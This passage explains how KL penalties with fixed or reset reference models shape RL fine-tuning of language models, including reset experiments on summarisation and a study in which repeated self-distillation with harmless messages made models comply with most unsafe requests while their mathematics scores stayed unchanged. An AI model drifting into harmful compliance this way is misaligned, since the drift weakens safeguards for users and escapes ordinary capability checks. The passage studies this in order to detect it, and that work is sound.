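Replacing the reference also changes which abilities the penalty protects. With a fixed reference, the penalty pulls the policy away from abilities it has gained during training. After a refresh, the reference has those abilities too, so the penalty helps to preserve them. But if the policy lost an older ability before the refresh, the new reference also lacks it, and the penalty works against relearning it.

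### What recipes cannot establish

A successful recipe shows that its choices can work together, but not what each one contributed. *DAPO* reports that accuracy rose from 30% with plain GRPO to 50% as the team added five techniques, but removing the KL penalty is not one of the listed steps. UloRL removed the penalty along with adopting other parts of DAPO, so its success doesn't show what removing the penalty contributed.

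Comparing recipes doesn't isolate the penalty's effect either, because their other settings differ too much. For example, DAPO's limit on each step let a token's probability rise by up to 28%, while the limit in DeepSeek-R1's first stage let it rise to as much as 11 times its previous value. Developers also seldom publish failed runs, so the published recipes may make training without a penalty look better than it is.

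The tests reported with a recipe may also not cover what the model lost. DAPO's main results are for AIME alone. They show that a model can become good at competition mathematics without a KL penalty, but they don't measure its translation or its refusals. The controlled comparisons described earlier are better evidence on forgetting, although they used smaller models and shorter training.

### Resetting the reference in RLHF

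Ackermann and colleagues ran a controlled test of reference resets on Reddit summaries, searching for a good β both with and without resets. In the runs with resets, they replaced the reference model every 200 steps. For the Pythia models, they tried β values from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets and from 0.03 to 0.10 without. They used a gold reward model to label the training preferences and to judge the final summaries against reference summaries. The table gives win rates in per cent.

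| Model | SFT model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the models and made almost no difference for the fourth. The smaller Pythia model with resets beat the larger one without them.

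A simple explanation would be that resetting the reference just weakens the penalty. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every stage multiplies the probability of a response by exp(r/β) and rescales. After k stages the policy is

π_k(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp( k r(y) / β )

where ρ is the original reference. This is also the optimum for a fixed reference with a penalty of β/k. Four stages at β = 1, for example, lead to the same policy as a fixed reference with β = 0.25.

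Ackermann and colleagues therefore compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. The two should have the same optimum after five stages. After 1,200 steps the learned rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the gold score was much higher with resets. They also tried keeping the original reference and decaying β, dividing the initial β by two in the second stage, by three in the third, and so on. This did better than a fixed β but not as well as resets.

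The proposed explanation is that resets lead the policy to regions where the reward model is more accurate. Within each stage, the learned reward rises quickly and then levels off. If training continues, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles where small changes in its weights barely affect the reward. The reward model's errors on the policy's responses also fell during this period. The next stage starts from that region, and the new reference keeps the policy close to it. A decaying β, by contrast, loosens the penalty but still pulls the policy towards the original model.

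Some of their other results support this account. Longer stages gave a better gold score for a given KL, although stages of 400 steps took too much computing time to use routinely. Resets changed the win rates of direct preference optimisation by only −1.4 to +1.8 points. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because the method has no separate reward model whose errors a policy could exploit. However, their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens.

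The advantage did not carry over to general instructions. On AlpacaFarm, resets did better than an ordinary KL penalty by 0.5 points for the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models, but worse by 0.5 and 3.6 points for the two larger ones. Both experiments measured only response quality on the trained task, so neither tested whether resets affect how well a model retains other abilities.

### How small steps add up

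A penalty with a moving reference limits how far the policy moves between refreshes, but not how far it moves in total. Suppose a model's output is a number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean shifts by d, the KL between the old and new curves is d²/2, whichever curve is the reference. A shift of 0.2 between refreshes therefore gives a KL of 0.02. Ten such shifts in the same direction move the mean by 2.0, so the KL from the starting model is 2.0, while the ten separate KLs add up to only 0.2.

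The total depends on whether the shifts point the same way. The table compares shifts that always go in one direction with shifts that go up or down at random.

| Refreshes | KL from the latest reference | KL from the start, same direction | Average KL from the start, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 12.50 | 0.50 |

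The KL that the penalty measures is the same in every row. If the KLs in the table were for an old task with right and wrong answers, the bound given earlier would limit the change in accuracy to 10 points after one refresh. After ten refreshes in the same direction, it would allow a change of 100 points, the full range of accuracy.

Reinforcement learning will probably move the policy at least somewhat in a consistent direction, because the same reward applies in every stage. Much of that movement may be the improvement developers want. To detect the rest, they can keep a copy of the original model and regularly measure the KL from it, including on prompts that test abilities they want to preserve. Measuring the KL doesn't restrict the policy, and it takes little computation with a small sample of prompts.

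### Misalignment from repeated self-distillation

An experiment from October 2026 gives an example of harmful change building up when a model's target moves with it. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, repeatedly trained models to match copies of themselves that saw a harmless extra message. They started with two models of 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and Qwen3, and 20 harmful requests that both models refused or answered safely. In the version with the largest effects, each update had three steps:

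1. Give the current model a request together with a short message, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and let it write a response.
2. Train the model to give the same token probabilities without the message.
3. Use the updated model as the teacher for the next request.

The messages did not make the original models more likely to comply with harmful requests. But after repeated training, the models complied with most of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, none of which were in the training data. The table gives compliance rates in per cent for training with the message "Excellent".

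| Training | Phi-4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 31 |
| Harmful requests, responses written by the teacher | 94 | 97 |
| Selected harmless requests, responses written by the teacher | 70 | 83 |
| Selected harmless requests, responses written by the student | 70 | 53 |

The models with the highest rates had gone through the 20 harmful requests only four times for Phi-4 (80 updates) and six times for Qwen3 (120 updates). When the student wrote the responses to the harmful requests, compliance rose to between 47% and 57%. Replacing the fixed message with comments from a simulated user, who praised refusals, also raised compliance in Qwen3, to as much as 64%.

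In a control experiment, the researchers froze the teacher at the original model, and compliance did not rise. This links the effect to letting the teacher change, which both moves the target probabilities and produces newly written text. The control doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, because the frozen teacher also kept supplying the same 20 safe responses.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the message slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities and that each round builds on the previous shift, much as in the bell-curve example. They found that the KL from the original Qwen3 model grew as training continued, mostly in the first few tokens of a response, where refusals usually begin. The effect also depends on the direction of the shift, since harmful compliance fell or stayed about the same with the message "Do not help with my request". The misaligned models' scores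 in school mathematics and instruction following did not fall, so general tests of ability would not have revealed the change.

The effect is this large partly because the researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest harmful scores on a separate set of questions, after excluding models that produced too much broken text. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not cause misalignment. The researchers found ones that did by using a search method that relied on responses from an already misaligned model. The effects of those harmless requests were smaller on a second benchmark, StrongREJECT, with no significant rise for Qwen3 when the student wrote the responses. The study covers two model families with up to 32 billion parameters. Within Qwen3, the effect grew with size, from a slight fall in compliance at 0.6 billion parameters to a rise of 64 points at 32 billion.

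In self-distillation, the extra message pushes the model away from its current behaviour at every update. Immediately after a reference reset, however, the KL penalty doesn't push the policy in any direction, and later it only pulls the policy back towards the latest reference. Any consistent drift must come from elsewhere in training, most obviously from the reward. A reward that slightly favoured compliant openings could therefore weaken refusals a little in each stage, and each reset would make the weaker refusals the baseline for the next stage.
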